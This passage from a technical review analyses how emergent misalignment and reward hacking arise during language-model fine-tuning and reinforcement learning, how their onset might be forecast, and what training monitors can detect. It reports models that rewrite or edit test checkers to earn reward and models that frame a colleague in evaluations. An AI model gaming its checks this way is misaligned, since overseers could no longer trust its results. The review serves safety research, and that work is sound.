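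Rao and colleagues' finding is a fair challenge to the idea of a general internal signature, but weaker evidence against Turner and colleagues' original result. They compared the peak in $c_t$ from the rank-1 runs with misalignment scores from the rank-32 runs. They used one of Turner and colleagues' data sets but measured adapters on the attention layers, whereas Turner and colleagues had shown that an adapter on a single weight matrix is enough to cause emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a reply, objects that the comparison covers one data set and has no repeated seeds, no significance test and no null model to show what $c_t$ would look like by chance.

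A random walk would be a useful null model. Its movements before and after any step are independent, so in a space with many dimensions $c_t$ is close to zero. If a vector drifts by $\mu$ per step and noise adds a variance of $s^2$ per step in total, then over five steps each way

$$c_t \approx -\frac{1}{1 + s^2/(5\mu^2)}$$

When the drift slows down, $c_t$ rises from near $-1$ towards zero even if the drift's direction stays the same. A right-angle turn also gives zero. A peak can therefore mean either that the adapter turned or that noise briefly outweighed the drift, and noise might explain the many peaks in the later phases. Rao and colleagues left out very small movements, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

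### Whether the model's history matters

Rao and colleagues ran risky phases before and after a safe phase. This comes close to a test for hysteresis, because the risky phases use the same data and differ only in the model's history. The apparent immunity would have been evidence of hysteresis, but it disappeared when length was controlled for.

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. According to OpenAI's account, 30 steps, or 120 examples, were enough to bring its misalignment rate back to zero. This fast realignment shows that the misaligned state is not stable under good data. Because the data changed, it does not show whether both states are stable under the same data. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving a misalignment rate of 0.5 per cent after 35 steps. But by the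 end of training, the model given health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code, so the habit of writing insecure code can outlast the broader misalignment.

Training on a mixture of good and bad examples would allow a proper test for hysteresis. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. A researcher could train both the original model and an already misaligned one on a mixture with a share of bad examples just below the threshold. If there is hysteresis, the two models would continue to behave differently for a long time.

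*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) did something similar for another kind of fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer in a pair over the other. A setting called $\beta$ controls how strongly it does so. Pollanen trained Mistral-7B either for 200 steps at $\beta = 0.01$, or for 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. Over five seeds, the average score on logic questions was $+0.29$ without the stronger phase and $-0.12$ with it ($p = 0.032$). But the models that went through the stronger phase also trained for twice as many steps, so the comparison needs a third group trained for 400 steps at 0.01. The study measured logic and other abilities rather than emergent misalignment, but its design would also work for studying that.

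### Noise or a steady push

Fine-tuning often leaves little time for a metastable state. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps, with 128 examples per step and two seeds for each model. At each checkpoint, they compared the alignment of a model trained on insecure code with that of one trained on secure code. The table gives the final difference in alignment on a ten-point scale and the last checkpoint at which the difference was not statistically significant.

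| Model | Final difference, seed 100 | Final difference, seed 200 | Last safe step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 8 and 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 24 and 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | 28 (seed 200) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | 36 (seed 200) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | 32 (seed 200) |

The other seven models showed no significant effect with either seed. DeepSeek-V3.1 began to change soon after step 8, when it was still learning the task or had only just learned it. Kramers' law requires a model to settle in a valley first, and eight steps leave hardly any time for that.

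The seeds also seem to differ in degree rather than falling into two groups. In the three models where only one seed had a significant effect, the other seed's difference was in the same direction and between a third and three fifths as large. However, two seeds are too few to be sure, and the scores are noisy.

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes late, after a model has learned 93 per cent of the task on average. For DeepSeek-V3.1, however, it began only a fifth of the way through training. The definition of onset also makes the measured onset later, because a small early rise in misalignment is not counted until it becomes significant. When trained on bad medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only 39 per cent of the task. The timing seems to depend on how close the training data are to the test questions.

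One result on the learning rate counts against an escape. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3 per cent of the default learning rate, the model kept 97.7 per cent of its performance on the task, while the difference in alignment fell from 2.38 to 0.56 points. In escape theory for plain SGD at a fixed batch size, this reduction in learning rate multiplies the exponent in the waiting time by 33. Even a modest exponent of 3 would become about 100, and the model would practically never switch, yet about a quarter of the misalignment remained. This is easier to explain if the smaller steps carried the model only part of the way to a misaligned state.

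Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for separate states directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. If a barrier separated broadly misaligned solutions from better-aligned ones, some runs might have ended with a similar training loss but much better alignment. Some runs seemed to do this when tested on 24 questions, but with 200 or more, no run had both a lower loss than another and an alignment score more than about 4 points out of 100 higher. Alignment generally worsened as the training loss fell. This also fits Schreiber and Goldstein's timing, because the loss can keep falling after the task score has levelled off. But these comparisons would not have revealed a barrier that every run crossed early.

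Wang and colleagues propose a mechanism that could steadily push a model towards misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features, and found one that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. They suggest that fine-tuning strengthens such features because they make the bad answers in the training data more likely, which lowers the loss. If so, the aligned model starts fine-tuning on a slope, with no barrier to cross. The feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data were bad, while the misalignment rate was still zero, which again suggests gradual change below a threshold.

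Rao and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Schreiber and Goldstein did not time the onset at several batch sizes or branch many runs from one checkpoint, so their results don't rule out that noise affects when a particular run changes.

A barrier could also separate a narrow solution, in which the model gives bad answers only in the training domain, from a broad one. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) argues that the broad solution has a lower loss and is more stable, according to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026). That could explain why models reach the broad solution, but not how long they take. To test for a barrier, a researcher could keep a model narrow by penalising any change in its answers outside the training domain, then continue training without the penalty and measure how long the model stays narrow,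 across about twenty seeds and several batch sizes. If the model began to generalise immediately and at a similar speed in every run, the data alone would be enough to explain the change.

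## Reward hacking during reinforcement learning

In the fine-tuning experiments, the model was trained on the same bad answers whatever it did. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A behaviour must therefore occur by chance before training can reinforce it.

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) gave models programming problems with a note that a function called run_tests() would check the solution. A model could earn full reward by solving the problem or by writing its own run_tests() that accepts anything. In many runs, hacks were rare at first and then spread to more than half of the answers.

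### A plateau that ends without noise

Suppose a model can give only two answers, an honest one and a hack that earns $\Delta$ more reward. The model has a score for each, and softmax turns the two scores into probabilities, $p$ for the hack and $1-p$ for the honest answer. The average reward rises with the hack's score at a rate $\Delta p(1-p)$ and falls with the honest answer's score at the same rate. Following this gradient widens the gap between the scores at a rate $2\Delta p(1-p)$. Each unit of gap changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$, so

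$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

With $\Delta = 1$ and a starting value of $p = 0.001$, the probability of the hack is still only 0.005 after 400 units of time. It reaches 0.1 at about 500 units and 0.9 only about 13 units later. The equation has no noise, and there is no barrier because $dp/dt$ is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so this is not an escape from a metastable state, although the curve looks like one. The wait is about $1/(2\Delta p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the starting probability, so it is ten times longer if the hack starts out ten times rarer.

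Theorists know such plateaus from bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a few actions with fixed average rewards. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) compares two runs with exact gradients and three actions. The learner was close to the optimum after 100 iterations when the best action started with a probability of 5 per cent, but needed more than 7,000 when the best action started at 1 per cent and a different action at 5 per cent. According to *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024), plateaus also occur when learning from random samples, and can last as long as a constant divided by the best action's starting probability. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, trace the problem to updates from bad actions, which strengthen the dominant action and can at first make the best one even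 rarer. They give more weight to surprising successes and prove that the time to escape the plateau in a bandit then grows only with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio.

Language models often train with a method called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The standard version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the two-answer example this is $\Delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so for large groups the equation becomes

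$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\,[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$$

The time for $p$ to rise from 0.001 to 0.1 falls from 500 units to 29, and it now scales as $1/\sqrt{p_0}$. It no longer depends on the reward advantage $\Delta$, so a hack that gets slightly more reward spreads as fast as one that gets much more, provided that no other reward varies. If $p$ is well below one over the group size, most groups contain no hack and the time scales as $1/p_0$ again.

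Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) allows a rough check. The company trained a one-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word in each run. The forecasts below come from the two equations, with the time scale set to match the run that rewarded "forgotten".

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories had it | Forecast without normalising | Forecast with normalising |
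|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 47 | 27 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 147 | 51 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 218 | 62 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Just over 100 | 431 | 88 |

The normalised equation does much better, although the data are limited. The shares match counts of 50, 10, 3, 2 and 1 in 640 stories, so the figure for "Tuesday" probably comes from a single story. Prime Intellect concludes that rare hacks emerge slowly but are still unsafe. That is reasonable for a hack that occurs once in 640 answers, but it does not follow for one that occurs once in a million, because most runs would never sample it.

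### Waiting for the first hack

If each training step samples $n$ answers, a hack appears about $np$ times per step. When $np$ is large, random fluctuations average out and the equations above apply. When it is small, the wait for the first hack is memoryless, with a mean of $1/(np)$ steps. With $p = 10^{-6}$ and 256 answers per step, the mean wait is about 3,900 steps, and a run of 200 steps has a 5 per cent chance of producing at least one hack.

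Whether the whole wait is memoryless depends on how much the model learns from each hack. Suppose every hack multiplies $p$ by a factor $f$ and nothing else changes it. The waits between hacks are then memoryless, but each is on average $f$ times shorter than the one before. Adding up their means and variances gives

$$\text{mean wait} = \frac{1}{np_0}\cdot\frac{f}{f-1}, \qquad \text{CV} = \sqrt{\frac{f-1}{f+1}}$$

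where CV is the coefficient of variation. If each hack raises $p$ by 1 per cent, the CV is 0.07 and the take-off is nearly as regular as clockwork. If each hack doubles $p$, the CV is 0.58, and if each multiplies it by ten, 0.90. So the forecast should be a constant rate only if hacks are rare and one or two are enough to start the take-off.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many successes a behaviour needs before it takes off in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. Their small models played a puzzle game in which a key usually opens a chest, but after two failures it is better to try a hammer. They made that switch rare in the games used for pretraining, then trained with GRPO. The model has to discover switching in the same way it would discover a hack, though switching is not itself a hack. Near the boundary, runs usually learned to switch for all nine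 rules of the game (53 of 210 runs) or for none (138 runs), while 19 fell in between.

The number of groups in a run expected to contain at least one winning switch can be calculated before training. Across 400 runs, half took off when this number was about 35, one in ten when it was about 10, and nine in ten when it was about 80. If a single success were enough, half would have taken off at 0.7. If every successful group gave the same chance of take-off, set so that half the runs took off at 35, then 18 per cent would take off at 10 and 80 per cent at 80. The measured proportion rises more steeply, so successes seem to build on one another. The expected number also predicted how often runs would learn a switch that none had learned on the original budget. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs took off, against a forecast of 15.1.

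In the runs that failed, RL kept rewarding the key, which reduced the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. This downward push is the closest thing to a barrier in these experiments, since the average update makes the rare action less likely and only enough successes can reverse that. But the push also makes later successes rarer, so the chance of take-off falls during a failing run, whereas it would stay constant in a true metastable state.

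In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed how likely models were to hack at the start of RL. The models had to reach a target number by arithmetic but could also edit the file that checked the answer. With RL alone, only two of eight models learned to hack. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 worked solutions, 1.2 per cent of which contained hacks, and repeated the RL. Several models that had not learned to hack before began to do so within 100 steps, and one ended with a hacking rate above 96 per cent, although Llama-3.1-8B still did not hack. Three smaller models began hacking earlier when 10 or 20 per cent of the fine-tuning solutions contained hacks than when 5 per cent of the same number did.

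### Why hard problems favour hacks

A hack often earns exactly as much as a correct solution, so it has an advantage only over failures. Let $h$ be the probability of a hack on some problem and $c$ that of a correct solution, both with reward 1, while failures earn nothing. For softmax scores, the gradient gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{h}{c} = (h-c)(1-h-c)$$

Whichever is more common, correct solutions or hacks, gains on the other until failures disappear. On an easy problem, correct solutions displace a rare hack. On a problem that the model almost never solves, correct solutions are too rare to displace the hack, which can then spread to easier problems because the model uses the same parameters for both.

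This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that hacking appeared earlier when training started with the easy problems than with many other orders, perhaps because the hard problems were then grouped together late in training. Prime Intellect found a related effect in a task where the secret word earned extra reward on top of the visible score. Hacking took 38 steps to spread when the visible task was practically impossible, about 50 when the model had already mastered it, and 58 to 77 when the model could still improve.

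Training can plateau for the same reason when a model is learning to solve problems honestly. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen et al., 2026) analyses a simple transformer that is rewarded only for the final result of a chain of steps. For chains beyond a certain length, the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small. Progress is steady if the training problems range smoothly from short to long, because learning each length makes the next one learnable. With large gaps between lengths, the model stays on a long plateau and then improves abruptly. A sudden rise in reward during RL is therefore not in itself a sign of hacking.

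### How regular the onset is

Deng and colleagues have the best data on when reward hacking begins. They recorded 325 RL runs and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. Runs with a higher hack rate before training did not always have an earlier onset, because the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem also affected the timing.

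Their simulator, SimHack, tracks the probabilities, on each problem, of a correct answer, a hack and any other outcome. It learns from finished runs how an outcome on one problem shifts these probabilities on all the others. They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then forecast the onset of hacking in a model with 4 billion under eight training recipes, each run with ten seeds. The forecasts of the median onset were off by 11.3 per cent on average. Using five real runs of a recipe to forecast the other five gave an error of 23.5 per cent. One recipe had zero error under both methods, presumably because its runs typically never reached the threshold and so were counted as starting to hack at the last step. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9 and 26.9 per cent.

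The gap between real runs shows how much of the timing is due to chance. If the onsets were memoryless, the medians of two sets of five runs would differ by about 96 per cent on average. The observed difference of 27 per cent corresponds to a coefficient of variation of roughly 0.4, which suggests steady amplification with moderate randomness. With that much variation, even a perfect forecast would miss the median of five runs by about 15 to 20 per cent, so SimHack could hardly have scored better.

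The simulator can also help choose between training recipes. Deng and colleagues used it to select four problem orders, which delayed the onset of hacking in real runs by 96.6 per cent on average compared with four standard orders. But the simulator needs about ten earlier runs in which models learned the same hack on the same problems, so it cannot forecast a hack that nobody has yet seen.

The effect of group size, the number of answers per problem, depends on whether the total number of answers is fixed. Deng and colleagues found that larger groups can make hacking start earlier. They kept the number of problems per step the same, so larger groups meant more answers and more chances of a success. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, who kept the total number of answers fixed, found that larger groups take off less often. In their setup, larger groups meant fewer of them, and a second success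 within a group adds little.

### From hacking to broader misalignment

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else changes when a model learns to hack. They told a model about possible hacks, either in its prompt or through extra training on synthetic documents, and then trained it with RL on coding tasks where the hacks worked. Models that learned to use the hacks also behaved badly on unrelated tests, whereas training on the documents alone had not raised the misalignment score. The researchers reduced the spread of bad behaviour with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents the hack as acceptable.

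Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). With hints in the prompt, all four learned to hack under most settings. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack with both seeds, but neither GPT-OSS model did with either. The misalignment was much less consistent. In the Olmo runs with documents alone, it averaged 5.7 to 12.8 per cent over six tests, mostly because of one that tested whether the model would frame a colleague. In the run with the highest average, the model framed the colleague 65 per cent of the time, while the other five tests averaged 2.4 per cent.

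For nearly all runs, Golechha and colleagues measured misalignment only at a checkpoint just after hacking peaked, so those measurements can't show whether the misalignment appeared suddenly. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tested every saved checkpoint of their coding models. The share of answers that hacked the reward passed 25 per cent near step 164, and misaligned answers to general questions began to rise about five steps later. Because the two changes were so close together, a forecast of the hacking would also have warned of the misalignment.

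### Estimating the hack rate from samples

A developer can make this kind of forecast without mapping the loss landscape. The first step is to estimate $p$ by sampling many answers from a checkpoint and counting the hacks. Ten hacks are enough for a rough estimate, so measuring a probability of one in 10,000 takes about 100,000 answers. If a million answers contain no hack, $p$ is probably below 3 in a million. A run of 200 steps with 256 answers each would then have at most a 14 per cent chance of producing a hack, unless training raises $p$ in some other way. Deng and colleagues sampled about a million answers before training, 1,024 for each of 992 problems. Separate estimates for each problem are important because an average of one in 100,000 could come from a single problem with a hack rate of 1 per cent, where amplification would begin much sooner.

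For rarer behaviours, importance sampling draws answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then weights each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested such a method on events as rare as one in a billion, in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes an alternative that samples from the original model and concentrates on partial answers that seem likely to lead to the rare behaviour.

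These estimates can be far too low if the altered model misbehaves differently from the model being studied. The research group EleutherAI tracked the hack rate of GPT-OSS-20B while fine-tuning it on examples of hacks. At the first checkpoint, the true rate was about 0.03 per cent, but the importance sampling estimate was 100,000 times smaller. The altered model reasoned openly about cheating, while most of the real early hacks came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce cheating code. The trend in the estimates still identified which hacks would become common. However, the test was easy because it mostly required distinguishing a model trained on hacks from models trained on other data, and it did not involve RL.

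Beigi and colleagues looked for an earlier signal by showing each checkpoint a fixed set of hacks and asking whether each solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The share of hacks that the model fully explained passed 35 per cent near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. Among checkpoints with a hack rate below 5 per cent, the average rate 20 steps later was 37 per cent for those that scored high on this test and 5 per cent for those that scored low. But a hack rate below 5 per cent could be 0.1 or 4 per cent, and amplification would take far longer from 0.1 per cent. A precise estimate of $p$ might therefore have separated these checkpoints as well as the test did.

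Beigi and colleagues rewarded a hacking model only for correct solutions until its hack rate fell to 3 per cent, then restored the flawed reward. The hack rate returned to 25 per cent in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. They connect this to the model's lasting knowledge of the hacks. In the two-answer example, however, the ratio of waiting times would be the same if the first run had started from a hack rate of 0.1 per cent with normalised rewards, or 0.4 per cent without.

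## Warning signals and what a training monitor can forecast

A developer can forecast reward hacking by sampling the model's outputs and counting the hacks, because the model already hacks occasionally. This doesn't work for a behaviour that has never occurred, so a monitor has to detect changes in how the network moves during training before its behaviour switches. Ecologists and climate scientists have long looked for such changes in the systems they study. They most often look for critical slowing down, in which a system takes progressively longer to recover from small disturbances.

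### How a weakening valley shows itself

Near the bottom of a valley the landscape is roughly a parabola with some curvature $k$, and a small displacement $y$ from the bottom follows

$$dy = -k\,y\,dt + \sqrt{2T}\,dW$$

Without noise, the displacement shrinks as $e^{-kt}$, so recovery takes about $1/k$. With noise, in each unit of time the kicks raise the average of $y^2$ by $2T$, while the restoring force lowers it by $2k$ times its current value. The two balance when the variance of $y$ is $T/k$. The autocorrelation, the correlation between the displacement now and the displacement a time $\Delta$ later, is $e^{-k\Delta}$. As the valley flattens, $k$ falls, so recovery time, variance and autocorrelation all grow.

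At a fold the curvature falls to zero. Let $\delta$ be the distance that the changing condition still has to go, and measure $y$ from the point where the valley bottom and the hilltop will merge. Close to the fold the slope of the landscape is about $\delta - cy^2$ for some constant $c$. The valley bottom is at $y = -\sqrt{\delta/c}$, where the curvature is

$$k = 2\sqrt{c\,\delta}$$

In the tilted double well, the signs develop like this:

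| Tilt $h$ | Barrier | Recovery time | Variance, relative to no tilt | Autocorrelation after one unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.082 | 0.76 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.025 | 1.17 | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| 0.38 | 0.0003 | 5.3 | 10.5 | 0.83 |

These numbers can also be used to predict when the fold will be reached. Since $k^2$ is proportional to $\delta$, a plot of $k^2$ against the tilt approaches a straight line that reaches zero at the fold. The line through the values at tilts of 0.2 and 0.3 reaches zero at 0.373, close to the true value of 0.385.

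Strong noise spoils the forecast because the particle leaves before the warning signs are large. At $T = 0.025$ and a tilt of 0.2, the mean wait has fallen to about 150 units, but the variance has risen by only half. At a tilt of 0.3, the barrier is no higher than the temperature, so the particle has probably already left unless the tilt grew quickly.

Critical slowing down also precedes continuous transitions, in which the resting state becomes unstable and the system moves away from it gradually. In a linear network with one hidden layer, for example, the force that pulls a small weight back to zero is proportional to $\beta - s$, the weight decay minus the strength of the feature, so recovery slows as a developer lowers $\beta$ towards $s$. With three layers, the force near zero is proportional to $\beta$ alone, so the recovery time does not depend on $s$, although the height of the barrier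 does.

*Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions* (2021) identifies a paradox. Many sudden changes in nature look like first-order transitions, such as freezing, but the popular warning indicators are characteristic of continuous transitions. The paper tries to reconcile the two through the spinodal, the point at which a metastable state becomes unstable, which this report calls the fold. The warning signs appear only if the system gets close to that point.

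Minibatch noise can hide the signs even then. Mori and colleagues derived a temperature of $\eta k L/B$ along a direction of curvature $k$. Dividing by $k$ gives a parameter variance of $\eta L/B$, which does not depend on the curvature, so a valley could flatten without the variance rising. The autocorrelation would still rise, but lowering the learning rate also raises it if the monitor counts the delay in steps, because each step shrinks the displacement by a fraction $\eta k$.

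A direct test that avoids both problems is to displace a copy of the network slightly, continue training it and time its return. But the displacement has to point in the direction in which stability is weakening. *Early warning signals* (2013), a review of the ecological work, mentions a study in which the direction of the disturbances determined whether slowing was detectable. A network has far more directions than an ecosystem. If the variance triples in one of a thousand equally noisy directions, the total variance rises by only 0.2 per cent.

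### Why a chance escape gives no such sign

When noise alone carries a system out of a valley, the curvature at the bottom never changes, so the recovery time, variance and autocorrelation stay the same until the switch. Ecologists nevertheless disagreed about whether any warning precedes such switches. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated stable systems and found that the runs that switched by chance were more likely than the others to show rising variance and autocorrelation beforehand. They meant this as a caution to anyone who tests warning signs on historical records of sudden shifts. The ecologist Drake argued that the pattern could be used to forecast chance switches, which the climate researchers Ditlevsen and Johnsen had considered impossible in 2010.

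Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, answered with a second simulation. They generated 20,000 series from each of two models: a population with two stable states, and a particle in a single valley with no other state to switch to. From each model they kept the few hundred series with an unusually large excursion, and found that variance and autocorrelation had usually been rising just before it. The pattern accompanies large excursions in general, including those after which the system returns to where it started.

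The pattern is also brief. Large-deviation theory implies that the wait for an excursion grows exponentially with the square of the excursion's size, while its duration grows only with the logarithm of its size. In the double well at $T = 0.05$, the mean wait is 660 units of time, and the climb from ordinary jitter to near the hilltop then takes about two. If that wait were 100,000 training steps, the climb would take about 300.

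Boettiger and Hastings concede that an excursion that is fast for the system may still be slow for the people managing it. In a large training run, 300 steps could be long enough for an automatic pause. But the monitor would have to measure the right quantity every few dozen steps, and it would also pause the run for many excursions that were about to fall back.

### Losses that begin to move together

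Hennick and Corlouer, in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, looked for a warning in the losses on individual examples. A new ability usually affects many examples at once, so their losses may start to fluctuate together before the average loss falls. To detect this, a monitor chooses $N$ test examples and records the loss $\ell_i$ on each of them at $W$ recent moments of training. It then computes the covariance matrix

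$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{t}\big(\ell_i(t)-\bar\ell_i\big)\big(\ell_j(t)-\bar\ell_j\big)$$

where $\bar\ell_i$ is the average of $\ell_i$ over the window. Two numbers summarise its eigenvalues $\lambda$. The *spectral heat capacity* is their variance. The *participation ratio*, $(\sum\lambda)^2/\sum\lambda^2$, is roughly the number of independent patterns in which the losses move.

Suppose the losses of 100 examples fluctuate independently with variance 1. Measured over a very long window, all the eigenvalues are 1, the heat capacity is 0 and the participation ratio is 100. If half of each loss's variance instead comes from a shared source, one eigenvalue rises to 50.5 and the others fall to 0.5. The heat capacity becomes 24.75 and the participation ratio 3.9, although each loss still has variance 1. The eigenvector of the large eigenvalue shows which examples have losses that move together,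 which gives a researcher a first idea of what the network is learning.

The method adds little computation to training. Suppose a developer measures 1,000 examples every 100 steps, in a run with 1,024 sequences of similar length per step. A forward pass takes about a third of the computation of a training step on the same data, so the monitoring adds about 0.3 per cent.

Hennick and Corlouer prove that the heat capacity gives early warning of second-order (continuous) transitions through critical slowing down. They also tested the two signals on deep linear networks, induction head formation, grokking and emergent misalignment. In each setting they already knew where a switch occurred, so they could compare the signal with it. The proof does not cover escape from an unchanged valley, and the signal can rise in at least two ways when no switch is near.

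One is a short window. Even if the losses are independent, chance correlations spread the eigenvalues, and their variance comes to about $N/W$. A hundred examples measured 20 times would then give a heat capacity of about 5. The other is ordinary learning. If all 100 losses fall steadily by one unit over the window, this trend adds about 8 to the largest eigenvalue. Subtracting each loss's trend before computing the covariance would separate fluctuation from progress, but it would also discard the trend, which was the more useful clue in most of the switches described so far.

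The choice of test examples also limits the method, because the covariance can reveal only changes that affect those examples. In the grammar task, a set of short statements on which both rules agree would show hardly any sign of a network switching rules. The set would need sentences where the rules disagree, like the one about the unicorn, and a researcher would think to include those only after suspecting there were two rules.

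### Alarms in runs that never switch

A warning sign is useful only if it is absent when no switch is coming, and few researchers have checked this. The closest evidence comes from grokking. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, notes that training loss and accuracy give no warning, since a network that has fitted its data may be about to generalise or may never do so. During training, a network's weights move mostly within a few dimensions. In earlier experiments on six arithmetic operations, Xu found that the curvature of the loss at right angles to these dimensions rose by a factor of 10 to 1,000, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalised.

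The networks that did not grok make this warning harder to rely on, despite its generous lead time. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* reports three geometric signals and concludes that no combination of them identifies in advance which runs will grok. One signal had the same value in every run. Another was noisy, and its values overlapped between runs that grokked and runs that did not. The third, which measures how much the order of training steps matters, separated the two groups only in hindsight. A lead time measured on successful runs shows how early the signal appears when a switch follows, but not how often a switch follows.

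The difference is large when switches are rare. Suppose a monitor judges every stretch of 1,000 steps, catches 90 per cent of the switches and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet stretches. If one stretch in 200 precedes a switch, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.005}{0.9\times0.005+0.05\times0.995}\approx 0.08$$

so eleven alarms in twelve are false. A developer might accept that if an alarm only triggers an extra test, but not if it stops the run.

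### The committor

The best possible forecast of which way a system will go next is a probability called the committor. For a state $x$, the committor $q(x)$ is the chance that the system reaches the new state before it returns to the old one. It is 0 in the old state and 1 in the new one. In between, its value must equal its own average after the next random kick, which for the particle gives

$$T\,q'' - U'\,q' = 0, \qquad q(x) = \frac{\int_a^x e^{U(y)/T}\,dy}{\int_a^c e^{U(y)/T}\,dy}$$

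where $a$ is the bottom of the old valley and $c$ that of the new one. In the double well at $T = 0.05$, with the old valley at $-1$ and the hilltop at 0, the committor is 0.012 at $x = -0.6$, 0.05 at $-0.4$, 0.20 at $-0.2$ and 0.5 at the top. A particle that has covered 60 per cent of the distance to the hilltop still falls back 19 times out of 20. Someone who knew the landscape perfectly would therefore have almost nothing to report until shortly before the crossing.

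The states with a committor of one half form a boundary called the stochastic separatrix. *Geometric early warning indicator from stochastic separatrix structure* (2026) bases a warning indicator on it in a model ecosystem with two states. For a neural network nobody can compute the boundary, but a researcher can estimate the committor at any checkpoint by branching $m$ copies from it, each with the same optimiser memory, and training every copy until it has either switched or settled back. The share that switches estimates $q$, with a standard error of

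$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{m}}$$

Twenty copies are enough to tell whether a checkpoint is near the boundary, since the standard error at $q = 0.5$ is 0.11. Measuring a committor of 0.01 to within a tenth of its value takes about 9,900 copies.

Doing this during training takes a lot of compute. With 20 copies of 500 steps each, checking every 1,000 steps would take ten times as much compute as the training run. Checking every 10,000 steps would double the total compute and nearly always miss a climb that lasts 300 steps.

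Finding the point at which a switch became likely takes much less compute after the switch has happened. Suppose a network switched somewhere between steps 40,000 and 41,000, and the developer kept a checkpoint every 50 steps. A search that halves the interval each time needs to test about five checkpoints, which takes $5 \times 20 \times 500 = 50{,}000$ steps of training. A researcher could then check whether a proposed warning sign appeared before that point or only after it.

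If all the copies switch at about the same step, the network is drifting, and that step is itself a good forecast.

### What a quiet run rules out

Without any warning sign, a developer still has the record of runs in which nothing happened. If switches occur at a constant rate $r$ per step, the chance that $n$ independent runs of $S$ steps all stay quiet is $e^{-rnS}$. Rates for which this chance is below 5 per cent are hard to reconcile with the record. That gives a bound with 95 per cent confidence:

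$$r \le \frac{\ln 20}{nS} \approx \frac{3}{nS}$$

One quiet run of 100,000 steps is therefore consistent with a rate of up to 3 switches per 100,000 steps. At that rate, the chance of a switch in the next 100,000 steps is $1 - e^{-3}$, or 95 per cent. A single quiet run can hardly rule out a later switch, although this upper bound does not mean that one is likely.

| Quiet runs | Largest chance of a switch in the next run of equal length |
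|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. A monitor that raised no false alarms in ten quiet runs could still raise them in up to a quarter of all such runs. It would take 59 quiet runs without a false alarm to bring that upper limit below 5 per cent.

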